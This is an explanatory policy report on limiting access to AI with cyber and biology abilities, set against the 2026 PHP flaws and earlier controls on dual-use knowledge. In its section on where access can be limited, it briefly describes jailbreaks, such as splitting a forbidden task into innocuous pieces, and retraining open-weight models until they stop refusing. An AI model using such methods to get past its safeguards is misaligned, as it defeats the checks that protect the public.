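# Limiting access to powerful AI in cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and scientific research

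## What is restricted, and why these three fields

Some AI models can find and exploit software flaws, or help design biological agents, well enough that their developers or governments limit who may use those abilities. These capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can be used for protection or research but also for attack. A security engineer and a criminal may ask a model for the same thing, and so may a vaccine researcher and someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous. An access regime is the set of rules on who may use a capability, for what purpose, and under what monitoring. Some regimes are just a filter that refuses certain questions. Others include a trusted access programme, which gives vetted users a model with fewer safeguards than the public version.

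People use the restricted AI abilities directly in cybersecurity and in scientific research, especially biology. The third field, critical infrastructure, covers services whose failure would endanger many people, such as power, water, health care, communications and banking. No AI ability is specific to this field, but it is included because software attacks can do the most damage there. For the same reason, its operators have a strong claim to use the restricted cybersecurity abilities for defense.

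### The PHP flaws of 2026

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, released an urgent fix for two flaws that could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. According to The Korea Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026), the security firm Calif found the flaws in August with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, during an OpenAI-funded audit of PHP's code. Google's security company Wiz found them independently some weeks later, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

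The flaws had been in the code for more than a decade. Wiz's researchers thought a human hacker would have had extraordinary difficulty exploiting them, and that AI removes this barrier (Satter, Marchandon and colleagues, *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble*, Reuters, 2026). People had noticed part of the problem in 2024, and PHP's security team considered several fixes. Each had drawbacks and nobody could see a practical way to attack, so the work stalled (*How AI helped expose critical flaws in the code powering most websites*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). In 2026, AI systems found a way to turn this known oddity into a working attack, and helped test the repairs. The attack method is the sensitive part, but its discovery also finally made the repair the maintainers' top priority.

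Humans still did a good deal of the work. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* quotes Daniel Card, a security consultant, who points out that a person decided where the model should look. Human skill also contributed to a cheaper discovery in July 2026, when Adam Kues of the security company Searchlight Cyber used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a way of taking over sites that run WordPress, the software behind about a third of the web. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) reports that the search took about ten hours and $25 of computing. The company sells early warning of such flaws, so it has reason to stress the threat, and the $25 leaves out Kues's skill in choosing the target, steering the model and checking its output. Even so, brokers pay many times as much for flaws of this kind.

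### From discovery to installed patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can abuse. An exploit is a working way to abuse it, and a patch is a change that removes the flaw. A flaw with no patch is called a zero-day, because defenders have had zero days to prepare. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. The oldest flaw it found was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

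Well-meaning finders usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they report the flaw privately to the maintainers and everyone involved keeps it secret (the embargo) until a patch is ready. The checklist in the PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) begins by advising maintainers not to panic or go public. The PHP flaws went through this whole process, with several mishaps. The dates below come mostly from the foundation's account, which @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* summarises in Japanese. The last two entries come from @IT's follow-up, *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026).

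| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A developer under contract to the PHP Foundation notices signs of one flaw |
| 30 July 2026 | Calif begins its audit |
| 11 August | Calif reports a working attack; OpenAI independently identifies the same cause |
| 24 August and 18 September | Wiz, then OpenAI, report further ways to attack |
| 17 October | One of Amazon's decoy servers records an attempt to use the flaws |
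| About 20 October | Details leak on social media |
| 21 October | PHP releases the patch, a day ahead of plan |
| 24 October | Attacks succeed against a researcher's decoy server |
| Early November | About 29 million of 46 million measurable servers remain vulnerable |

The patch took 71 days from Calif's report, even though the repair was the top priority. The faulty code lay deep in PHP, and some candidate fixes would have broken existing programs or created a new way to crash a site. Few people were available to do the work. The foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. Since July they also had to handle more than a hundred reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. AI makes such reports easy to produce. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a programme in which Calif is a partner,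 security engineers therefore check findings before maintainers see them.

Secrets get harder to keep as a release date approaches, because more people have to know them. Calif published a video of the attack by mistake, and Chainguard, a firm that had received the fix in advance, shipped repaired software too early. Ondřej Surý, who packages PHP for two versions of Linux, told The Indian Express (*Who keeps the internet running*) that waiting for the planned date was no longer safe because people had begun using AI to hunt for the flaws as soon as details got out.

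Releasing a patch increases the danger for a while, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and work back to the flaw, and AI tools speed this up. After the WordPress patch of 17 July, public exploit code appeared within hours and reports of mass attacks within two days. Website owners are much slower to respond. According to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026), a week after PHP released its fix, the internet-scanning firm Censys counted 11.2 million services on a fixed version and 32.5 million on a vulnerable one, and the rate of patching had dropped sharply after two days. The count is rough because more than 60 million other services hide their version. Many Linux suppliers also fix the code without changing the version number, so some of the servers counted as vulnerable are probably safe.

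Delay of this kind is normal. In Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, which CyberScoop summarised, organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch flaws on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to use, up from 32 days the year before. They fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%. The sample is large, with more than a billion records from the security firm Qualys alone, according to Abbasi (2026) in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*.

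By mid-November, the PHP flaws had not caused the disaster many expected. ITPro counted millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. The exploit depends on how each server is set up, so it is hard to build a version that works everywhere. The security firm Kaspersky described one attacker who found about 19,000 devices and chose 240 as targets, @IT reported. The confirmed break-ins were serious. In a network with ties to the US government, an attacker came in through a firewall, stole a password from its management server and tried passwords against every user account. A patch does not secure passwords and keys that have already been stolen, a practitioner argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part*, so damage from a flaw can appear months after it is fixed.

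### Why infrastructure raises the stakes

The PHP flaws affected a port, hospitals, banks and a railway at the same time because they all used the same free software. The Port of Rotterdam and many Dutch hospitals took their websites down as a precaution. Japan's tax agency did the same, and the lender Mitsubishi UFJ and East Japan Railway suspended some online services, according to The National's *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* (2026). No cranes or trains stopped, since these were mostly public-facing sites. But PHP also runs the control pages of network appliances and embedded devices, as Jamieson O'Reilly of the security company Dvuln told Information Age in *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*, and many PHP installations are unmaintained.

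Outdated systems make this worse. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* counts roughly 43 million PHP services that reveal their version, of which about 24 million run one so old that the project offers no finished update for it. The developers released repaired source code for three of those old versions, but an administrator has to build and install it. Industrial equipment is often even older. A pump controller or a hospital scanner may stay in service for decades, and its owner may have to wait for the manufacturer's approval or a planned shutdown before changing anything.

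AI speeds up attackers more than defenders. An attacker needs only one opening, and software can automate much of the search for it. Installing patches takes coordination between teams and careful testing, because a bad patch can stop a service. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) lists patching among the tasks that are hard to speed up. In October the US National Security Agency told PHP users to patch at once or disconnect. A ministry can manage without its website for a day, but a water utility has to keep supplying water, although it may be able to switch to manual control for a time.

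Anthropic used similar reasoning to choose members of Project Glasswing, its programme for giving invited organisations early use of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members from power, water, health care and other industries. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, but did not show how the company reached that number. The point about shared code does not depend on the estimate, since a single supplier's software may run in thousands of plants.

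### Why biology belongs here, and how it differs

Biology poses the same difficulty. A model that can suggest changes to a protein, plan an experiment or explain why one failed is useful to someone developing a medicine, and some of the same help would be useful to someone trying to make a pathogen. In both fields the worry is about uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with a model than with the tools already available. A model provides almost no uplift by stating a textbook fact that a search engine finds in seconds, but it might provide a lot by correcting a beginner's laboratory mistakes.

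The two fields differ in how quickly people can develop and distribute a fix. Programmers can write a patch in days or months, and each further copy costs almost nothing. Protection against a new pathogen takes far longer. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first vaccine backed by a large trial that December. Those nearly eleven months were a record, and relied on years of earlier work on related viruses. Factories then had to make billions of doses, and health workers had to give them one person at a time while the virus kept spreading.

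Biology also lacks a good counterpart to coordinated disclosure. Someone who discovers how to make a virus spread more easily can warn a government, which may prepare tests or drugs, but no one can remove the weakness from the human body as a maintainer can fix a flaw in software. In cybersecurity, if approved defenders get a capability a few months before attackers do, they can use that lead time to find and fix vulnerabilities. A few months of exclusive access to a biological model gives much less protection, so a restriction would have to last longer to be as useful.

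An exploit, however, is only code, so its author can test it repeatedly on a private copy of the target and use it the same day. A pathogen has to be produced in a laboratory, which takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and a model's advice supplies only part of that. These requirements give society other opportunities to stop an attacker. They also make biological uplift harder to measure, because someone who gets a good answer from a model still has to do the laboratory work to produce a working agent.

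### Where access can be limited

A developer or a government can set limits at five points:

- The model's files. The developer can keep them on its own servers or publish them for anyone to download.
- The service. A developer that keeps the files can still choose whether to offer the model at all, and in which countries.
- The account. OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, only to defenders it trusts. Limits of this kind depend on checking who the customer is.
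- The single request. The same customer may get help with one question and a refusal on the next.
- The finished product. Customers use a tool that contains the model without getting free use of the model itself. Anthropic sells one that scans a customer's code and suggests patches.

Limits on single requests usually rely on a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. It works mainly from the text, which often does not reveal the purpose. For example, "show that this bug can crash the server" is a normal request from a maintainer, but an attacker could ask the same thing. A strict classifier therefore blocks more harmless requests (false positives), and a lenient one lets more attacks through. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for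 a general public release of cyber abilities at the level of Mythos Preview.

Users can also try to get past the safeguards. A method that works is called a jailbreak. One example is splitting a forbidden task into pieces that each look harmless. A jailbreak is narrow if it unlocks one behaviour and universal if it unlocks a whole class of them. Universal jailbreaks are much more serious, because thousands of people can copy one after a single person discovers it.

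The later points on the list mostly don't apply to an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run. The developer can't see accounts or requests and can't withdraw the model. Users with modest skill can retrain it until it stops refusing requests. But a hospital or university can run the model on its own machines without asking anyone's permission or sending its data to another company.

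Developers can't use any of these limits to shut out attackers without also shutting out some defenders and scientists. The PHP case supports arguments both for and against limits. Without Calif's and Wiz's use of strong models, the repair would probably have stayed stalled. But somebody attempted the attack four days before the patch came out, and Amazon could not establish how that person had learned of the flaws, so it is unclear whether tighter limits on AI would have made any difference. The National Academies expect controlled access to gain some time but doubt that it can last. Controlled access is worth imposing if the harm it prevents exceeds the protection and research lost, which depends on what people do with that time and who is denied access.

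## Before 2025: earlier limits on dual-use knowledge and software

Governments and scientists were arguing over who may have dangerous knowledge long before AI models could find software flaws. Opponents of today's limits often cite the US encryption controls of the 1990s. Jaya Baloo of the security company Aisle says in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that those controls "primarily delayed defenders". That description is true of some earlier controls but doubtful for others.

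### Encryption exports

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each bit added to the key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. The United States long classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed a State Department licence to export it. In 1992 the government and the software industry agreed on an easier export process for mass-market programs with 40-bit keys. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study of the policy by an expert committee of the National Research Council, found no analytical basis for the 40-bit figure and attributed it to political compromise.

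A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA found one such key in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. A few months later, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found one in eight days, using a single $83,000 graphics computer.

Officials expected intelligence agencies to eventually lose much of their ability to read foreign messages, and wanted the controls only to delay that loss. The National Research Council concluded that the controls did slow the use of encryption abroad, because American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales and few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose products. The size of the effect is uncertain, since few Americans used encryption either. The controls did not stop the major powers from using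 encryption, because they wrote their own encryption software.

The controls also weakened security in the United States, although no law limited encryption there. Selling two versions of a program costs more than selling one, so companies often shipped the exportable version to everyone. Netscape offered Americans a boxed browser with 128-bit keys, but most used the free download, which had 40-bit keys because foreigners could download it too. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module that American customers could replace, and the committee expected that many would not.

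Some foreign customers could get stronger encryption products. Banks could buy encryption of any strength for money transactions, and foreign subsidiaries of American firms could usually get a licence. This early form of vetted access had gaps. One multinational had trouble supplying encryption to a support office in China because a Chinese company owned the site. Intruders copied files there that encryption would have helped protect.

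The government loosened the rules on encryption exports in steps. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the president moved commercial encryption to the more lenient Commerce Department in late 1996, and rules issued in January 2000 let companies export products with keys of any length to most buyers after a technical review. A federal appeals court had added to the pressure in May 1999, when it held that the restrictions on source code, the form of a program that people write and read, violated the right to free speech. Other courts had treated source code as a working tool that the government could control.

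Many web servers kept supporting the weak encryption long after the rules ended, and attackers found ways to use it against connections that should have been strong. According to *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, a talk listed on InfoconDB, such attacks affected up to 37% of the secure web servers that browsers trusted in 2015. An AI developer that weakens the public version of a model runs a similar risk, because most defenders will use whatever version is easiest to get.

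### The bird flu papers

By 2011, the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. That year, two teams altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his team's paper to the journal *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent his team's to *Nature*.

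That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended publishing the two papers' conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The board had no legal power over the journals (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). *Science* and *Nature* agreed in principle, provided that the government found a way to share the missing details with people who needed them (Scientific American, *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*), which would in effect have been a trusted access programme.

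Nobody built such a system in time. In February 2012 the World Health Organization called a meeting of 22 experts, who saw no quick way to set one up across so many countries' laws. They agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these papers, according to The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012). Fouchier and Kawaoka were themselves among the 22, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012).

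The board reversed itself in March after reading revised papers, backing Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. As NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains, the majority thought the revised papers would not soon enable anyone to cause harm and might help health officials watch for dangerous mutations. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's data could be misused immediately and that surveillance systems were too weak to benefit from it soon. Both groups still wanted a way to give sensitive findings only to people with a legitimate need.

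The Dutch government meanwhile treated the paper as an export. Fouchier at first refused to apply for a licence, though he could have faced up to six years in prison for publishing without one. He got it in April 2012, and both papers had appeared in full by June. A Dutch court upheld the licence requirement in 2013. An appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015 because the licence had already been granted, which left the lower court nothing to decide (Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015)). The courts never settled whether export law can cover a scientific paper.

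Ehrlich (2014), in *H5N1*, argues that the main failure was that officials did not spot the danger when the scientists designed the experiments. By the time a manuscript exists, the scientists already have the result and several people have read it. American policy moved in this direction from 2012, when agencies began giving extra scrutiny to funding proposals that involved both one or more of 15 dangerous pathogens or toxins and one or more of seven worrying effects, such as easier transmission. Epstein notes that the rules still covered only government-funded research in 2024. For AI, the episode suggests that developers should set up a vetting system before they have a model that needs it.

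### Hacking tools as exports

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries to coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. Each member writes the shared list of controlled items into its own law. In 2013 the members added to the list equipment and knowledge connected with "intrusion software", roughly software that gets past a computer's protections to take data or control. They wanted to stop sales of surveillance tools such as FinFisher.

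The drafters tried to spare researchers by leaving intrusion software itself uncontrolled and listing only the systems that create, deliver or command it, and the technology for developing it. But a working exploit is also technology for developing intrusion software, so a researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product and sends the company a demonstration might need a licence. Just Security warned that the wording could also cover programs that update themselves automatically. According to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, the security companies Symantec and FireEye made a similar complaint about ordinary protective software, which also changes how other code runs.

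In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement the controls. It withdrew the rule after many objections, and American negotiators reopened talks with the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response, the work of investigating and stopping an attack. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who took part in the talks, wrote in The Hill that the aim was to avoid disrupting internet defences. According to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, the later American rule includes these exemptions and focuses on exports for malicious use and to certain countries.

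The American proposal never took effect, so the objections to it were predictions, some of them from companies that sold products. The other governments still found them convincing enough to change the text, though it took four years to exempt work that most people agreed was useful.

The exemptions depend on purpose, which works fairly well for exports because a researcher knows who will receive the exploit and why. A safety classifier rarely has that information, so an AI developer that wants to make the same exception has to check its customers.

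### Flaws that a government keeps secret

An intelligence agency that discovers a software flaw can either tell the software's maker, who will fix it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it for spying. The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies weigh the flaw's intelligence value against the danger to the software's users. When the White House published the process's charter in November 2017, an official said that the government had given up some "really exquisite capabilities" by disclosing flaws (FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017)).

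The charter followed an embarrassing leak of National Security Agency attack tools by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers. The Washington Times (2017) linked the new openness to large attacks in which others used lost government tools. One was WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals in May 2017. While the agency kept the flaw behind WannaCry secret, everyone's systems remained exposed to it. Microsoft released a patch two months before the attack, but many computers did not have it.

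A company that withholds a powerful model is in a similar position, since thieves have a reason to steal the model. But disclosing a software flaw lets the software's maker fix it, whereas publishing a model gives more people access to it without making it less capable. The process also deals with flaws one at a time, which gets difficult when a model finds thousands of them.

### GPT-2, released in stages

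In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs. It released only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), because it feared that people would use the larger versions to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and one with 1.5 billion in November.

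OpenAI used the delay for research. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes work with four outside institutions that got early access or a legal agreement to use the model. At Cornell University, readers found hand-picked fake news stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. The rate rose to around 75% for the two larger versions, about the same as for real *New York Times* articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that it picked up each ideology fairly quickly.

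OpenAI also built a detector that recognised text from the largest version with about 95% accuracy. Attackers had ways around detection, though. Retraining the model on Amazon reviews cut the accuracy of a simpler detection method from at least 83% to 76%.

By November the company had found little evidence of misuse. People had discussed misuse on public forums, but most of them lacked the skill to do much. Solaiman and colleagues admit that this monitoring could easily miss governments and skilled criminals. The result is also hard to interpret, since the delay may have prevented harm or the model may have been too weak to cause much. Others could build similar models despite the delay. A group at Brown University published its own version, partly to show that it was possible, while Connor Leahy at the Technical University of Munich made one and decided not to publish it.

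Developers can slow down a staged release but cannot undo any stage of it. In 2022, Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the company's servers before releasing the files. Somebody leaked the files after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Structured access

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model files and let approved customers use the model over the internet. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) named this approach and argued that it should become normal for models with dangerous abilities. He points out that technical knowledge is hard to share selectively, because anyone who knows enough to do the useful things can usually do the harmful ones too. Microsoft researchers once published a chatbot without the code that produces its replies, because the replies were often offensive. Users either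 got no replies or found substitute code online and got the full chatbot, including its offensive replies.

A hosted model avoids this problem because people can use it but can't copy it. Shevlane describes two kinds of control. Use controls limit who may use the model and for what, through vetting, filters, monitoring or caps on the number of requests. Modification and reproduction controls prevent users from retraining the model to remove its safeguards, or from building a copy. Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as structured access, since anyone who downloaded a version could change it.

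One objection to limiting access is that it lets a few companies decide who may use an important technology. Shevlane replies that publishing a model gives people the freedom to use it but no say in how others use it, and that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. This answers the objection only if they do set them. Outside researchers also cannot study the model freely, though a developer could run their tests for them.

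### Did the controls mainly slow defenders?

Encryption is the strongest case for the claim, but it is a poor comparison for AI because it is mainly a protective tool. The US government restricted it so that its agencies could keep reading foreign messages, which was bound to weaken protection for honest users. A model that writes exploits is directly useful to an attacker, so limiting it can protect people in a way that limiting encryption could not.

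The Wassenaar case is closer to AI, and the critics were probably right that broad wording would have burdened defenders. The bird flu dispute provides less support. Flu researchers stopped some experiments for about a year, but they did so voluntarily, and the journals never published the redacted versions. The delay in releasing GPT-2 gave researchers time to work on detection.

Hosted AI models differ from earlier encryption programs mainly in that a developer can monitor and withdraw them, whereas nobody could take back an encryption program once it was abroad. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two models for everyone after the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals, whom it could not reliably identify (Hoefer 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). But withdrawing a model does not remove the exploits it has already written, which people can copy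 as easily as any other code.

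## 2025: the argument for giving defenders access first

In May 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argued that AI developers should plan whom to give access to as carefully as whom to keep out. Earlier export controls on encryption and hacking tools had focused mainly on keeping people out. IAPS's approach, called differential access, means shaping access to AI with advanced cyber abilities so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Its *Asymmetry by Design* gives developers a procedure for deciding who should get what access.

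Developers at the time usually decided how widely to release a capability by looking at how criminals might misuse it. They rarely checked whether software makers, hospitals or security firms could use it safely. Many defenders also lack the money and staff to adopt a new tool even when anyone can buy it, so merely permitting defensive use may not achieve much.

Attackers without access to the best models can still use an open-weight model that is slightly behind them or steal a better one, and a government can build its own. If developers deny a capability to all defenders, some attackers will eventually have it while the defenders still don't. IAPS calls this an "offensive overhang". This was a prediction unsupported by measurements, but the flaw that WannaCry exploited is a rough precedent, since users had no patch for it while the National Security Agency kept it secret.

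### Promote, manage or deny

IAPS describes three approaches, which become stricter as models become more capable. A developer can mix them, or use different ones for different customers.

The "Promote Access" approach is for lower-risk capabilities. The developer releases the model widely, perhaps as open weights, and may also offer discounts, training or early access to defenders who would otherwise be slow to adopt it. The drawback is that nobody supervises how people use the model.

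The "manage access" approach is for medium-risk capabilities and depends on vetting. In one illustration, makers of operating systems and large security companies get the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and independent researchers can use it to write a proof of concept (an exploit that demonstrates a flaw) but not to plan a campaign against a named target. Everybody else gets a version that refuses both. This system takes a lot of administration and may widen the gap between rich and poor defenders.

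Deny by default is for the most dangerous capabilities, such as a system that gives petty criminals the skills of a state, or one that finds flaws so quickly that coordinated disclosure stops working. Only a few defenders get access, and in the extreme case only the developer and governments do. Even then, the developer should look for ways to pass some benefit on to other defenders. This case was hypothetical in 2025, when the framework treated promoting access as suitable for many of the models then available. A year later, Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview from the general public.

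### How a developer would choose

Under the framework, the developer first measures the model's skills on a scale from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The scale runs from 0, for no skill, through 3, for a practitioner with several years' experience, to 6, for a well-resourced state. The developer rates the model by its highest score in any area of work, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5.

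A model's skill is only a stand-in for its risk, because estimating actual harm would require knowing in detail who might attack what. Test scores can also understate that skill. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that Google researchers improved language models' performance on a flaw-finding test by a factor of 20 by giving them ordinary coding tools and letting them correct their own mistakes. A hurried test could lead a developer to promote a model that it should have restricted.

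Next, the developer sets a goal. A goal such as "fewer flaws in open-source software" is too vague, since it could justify giving access to almost anyone. A developer that wants to catch flaws before release would choose the people who write and host the code, while one that wants to fix flaws in existing programs might choose security researchers.

The developer then rates possible defenders on two qualities. Criticality is how much damage would follow if someone attacked them successfully. Maturity is how well they protect themselves and how easily they could put the model to use. Three groups get priority:

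- Keystone defenders, such as Microsoft, Apple and the large cloud companies, score high on both.
- Low-maturity critical actors, such as many power and water companies, matter a great deal but have little capacity to adopt new tools.
- Force multipliers, such as independent researchers and universities, are less critical themselves but can find flaws that affect many others.

After assessing the model and the defenders, the developer chooses one of the approaches and decides how early to give defenders access and how much to help them. One suggestion is an industry-wide custom of giving major software makers 90 days to search their own code with a new model. The developer also needs a way to check identities, switch abilities on and off for each customer and watch for misuse.

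Monitoring is difficult because a security team's requests may reveal its employer's weaknesses, and the team will not want an AI company to store those requests. Developers also compete for customers, so one may offer lighter monitoring to win business.

This procedure works badly for water and power companies, which are among the defenders who most need help. Many would fail the baseline requirements, which include moderate security and a record of dealing with incidents. Many also run old equipment on isolated networks, where installing an AI tool would mean rebuilding much of the system. The framework's main answer is to work through these companies' equipment makers and security contractors, and its authors called for more active promotion of access in 2026.

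These companies may also have greater needs than finding unknown flaws. The framework reviews five attacks on infrastructure between 2015 and 2021 and attributes all of them wholly or mainly to misconfiguration, meaning poorly chosen settings. In the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, the remote login did not require a second proof of identity. A model that checks settings would have been more useful there than one that writes exploits, and a developer could probably share it more freely.

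### Four example schemes

IAPS offers four schemes as illustrations and does not recommend one over the others. Several could run at once, with different models.

| Scheme | Approach | Who uses the model | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator for infrastructure security | Promote | Many start-ups and established suppliers | Build products that spot intrusions and bad settings |
| Authorisation for security researchers | Manage | Many vetted researchers and academics | Find flaws and write proofs of concept, especially for open-source software |
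| Rapid response force | Manage | A small group of keystone defenders | Find flaws before release and detect break-ins sooner |
| Adversarial testing as a service | Deny by default | Very few people, at the developer or in government | Imitate a state's attack on a client and tell the client what they found |

The accelerator depends more on public policy than on access controls. A start-up with a promising tool still has to test it on industrial equipment and convince a cautious utility to buy it, so governments might provide test sites and subsidies.

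One difficulty with the scheme for researchers is that tens of thousands of people might qualify, and most have no large employer to vouch for them. Developers may also worry about being liable for what an approved researcher does. Governments could offer legal protection to developers that follow agreed safeguards. OpenAI later took much the same approach as the researcher scheme when it restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber to trusted defenders, while Anthropic's Project Glasswing looks more like the rapid response force.

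A testing service doesn't give clients access to the model, which makes it the hardest scheme for a dishonest client to abuse. But clients have to let the tester attack their systems. If the tester is an intelligence agency, clients may fear that it will keep the flaws it finds secret and exploit them. If the tester is a company, the organisations that need the service most may be unable to afford it.

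All of these schemes make the defenders with access more attractive targets, since stealing an employee's login may be easier than building a comparable model. The framework also gives no method for working out whether a restriction does more good than harm, which it says would first require much more research on realistic threats.

### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Restricting access to AI models is easier to justify if open release would help attackers more than defenders. If it would help defenders more, a developer could usually just release its models. Two American studies in 2025 examined whether AI would favour attackers or defenders, and neither found that one side would win overall.

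*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) starts from an older debate about whether hacking in general favors attackers or defenders. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. For example, attackers choose when and whom to strike, but defenders design the network and can watch what happens inside it. Lohn added 48 claims about the nature of cyber conflict that other scholars had compiled, then examined how AI would strengthen or weaken each argument and claim, at skill levels ranging from an error-prone assistant to a system better than any human expert.

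The result was a list of 44 expected effects, many of which could go either way. For example, AI may make code safer or sloppier, and it may help people understand complicated systems or build ones that nobody understands. Defenders can run a large model on their own machines with full information, while an attacker inside someone else's network has to avoid drawing attention. But attackers who expect defenders to soon find a flaw have a reason to use it immediately, so a head start for defenders might bring some attacks forward.

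Lohn expects AI to speed up both finding flaws and writing patches. But writing the patch has seldom been the main delay, since testing and installing it usually take much longer. AI that tests updates could therefore help defenders more than AI that writes them. Some hardware flaws have no easy patch, and finding those faster would mostly help attackers.

The study also cautions that a developer's control over access may be limited. A company can reject some customers and record what the others do, but this becomes impractical with enough users, and a rejected customer may find a less scrupulous supplier. A weaker model may also be good enough for a simple attack.

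Lohn describes these judgements as preliminary. They come from reading and structured brainstorming, and the 44 effects have no weights, so they can't be added up to reach a verdict. A shorter CSET brief from May 2025 explains that, to gain an advantage, defenders would need AI to do the work that now overwhelms them and would need to keep up with faster discovery of flaws. They could then use their power to slow attackers down, but the brief calls this advantage "far from guaranteed".

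Withers thought AI had helped defenders on balance up to September 2025, mainly by letting them monitor large networks and react quickly. Withers spent more of the study on how this could change, explaining that this was because a reversal would be serious, not because the evidence for one was stronger.

One possible cause is the cost of running the best models. Traditional security software is cheap enough for a company to run everywhere. Newer models do better the longer they work on a problem, so better results cost more in computing. A defender who wants full protection has to pay to cover all of the organisation's code, while an attacker can spend the same money on one promising part. The price of any given level of ability has fallen at least tenfold a year, which helps defenders, but well-funded attackers can keep moving to the latest model.

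Automating an entire attack would be a bigger change. Cyberattacks played a fairly modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which Withers attributes partly to the fact that sophisticated attacks take months to prepare. If AI cut that to hours, states could time attacks to support an invasion, and diplomats would have little chance to defuse the crisis. In 2025 such a system was speculative. Mythos Preview has since automated an important part of the work, finding and exploiting unknown flaws, though an attacker also has to choose targets and stay hidden.

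Attackers can also tolerate unreliable tools because a failed attempt often does them little harm, whereas a defensive system that locks out staff or installs a bad update can stop a business from operating. The July 2024 outage, caused by a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike, shows why companies hesitate to install patches automatically.

Much of this debate concerns well-equipped companies, but *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that most organisations are not like this. Its "trailing-edge organizations" depend on old software, have too few security staff and struggle to follow basic good practice. Promises that AI will soon prove all software secure are not much use to them. The same model could easily help a large software company more than its attackers, yet help attackers more than that company's customers.

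The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, said it was still uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and that the answer depends partly on choices about access. It also said that defenders in critical sectors have no standard way to check the quality of AI tools, which slows adoption, while attackers don't need one.

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested models in five private software environments, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers online. Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. Some repairs were also incomplete. After a defence had stopped the original exploit, a different one succeeded in 92 of 524 further tests, or about 18%. The tests were not independent, so that figure is not a general failure rate, but it suggests that defenders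 shouldn't count a flaw as fixed after one successful check.

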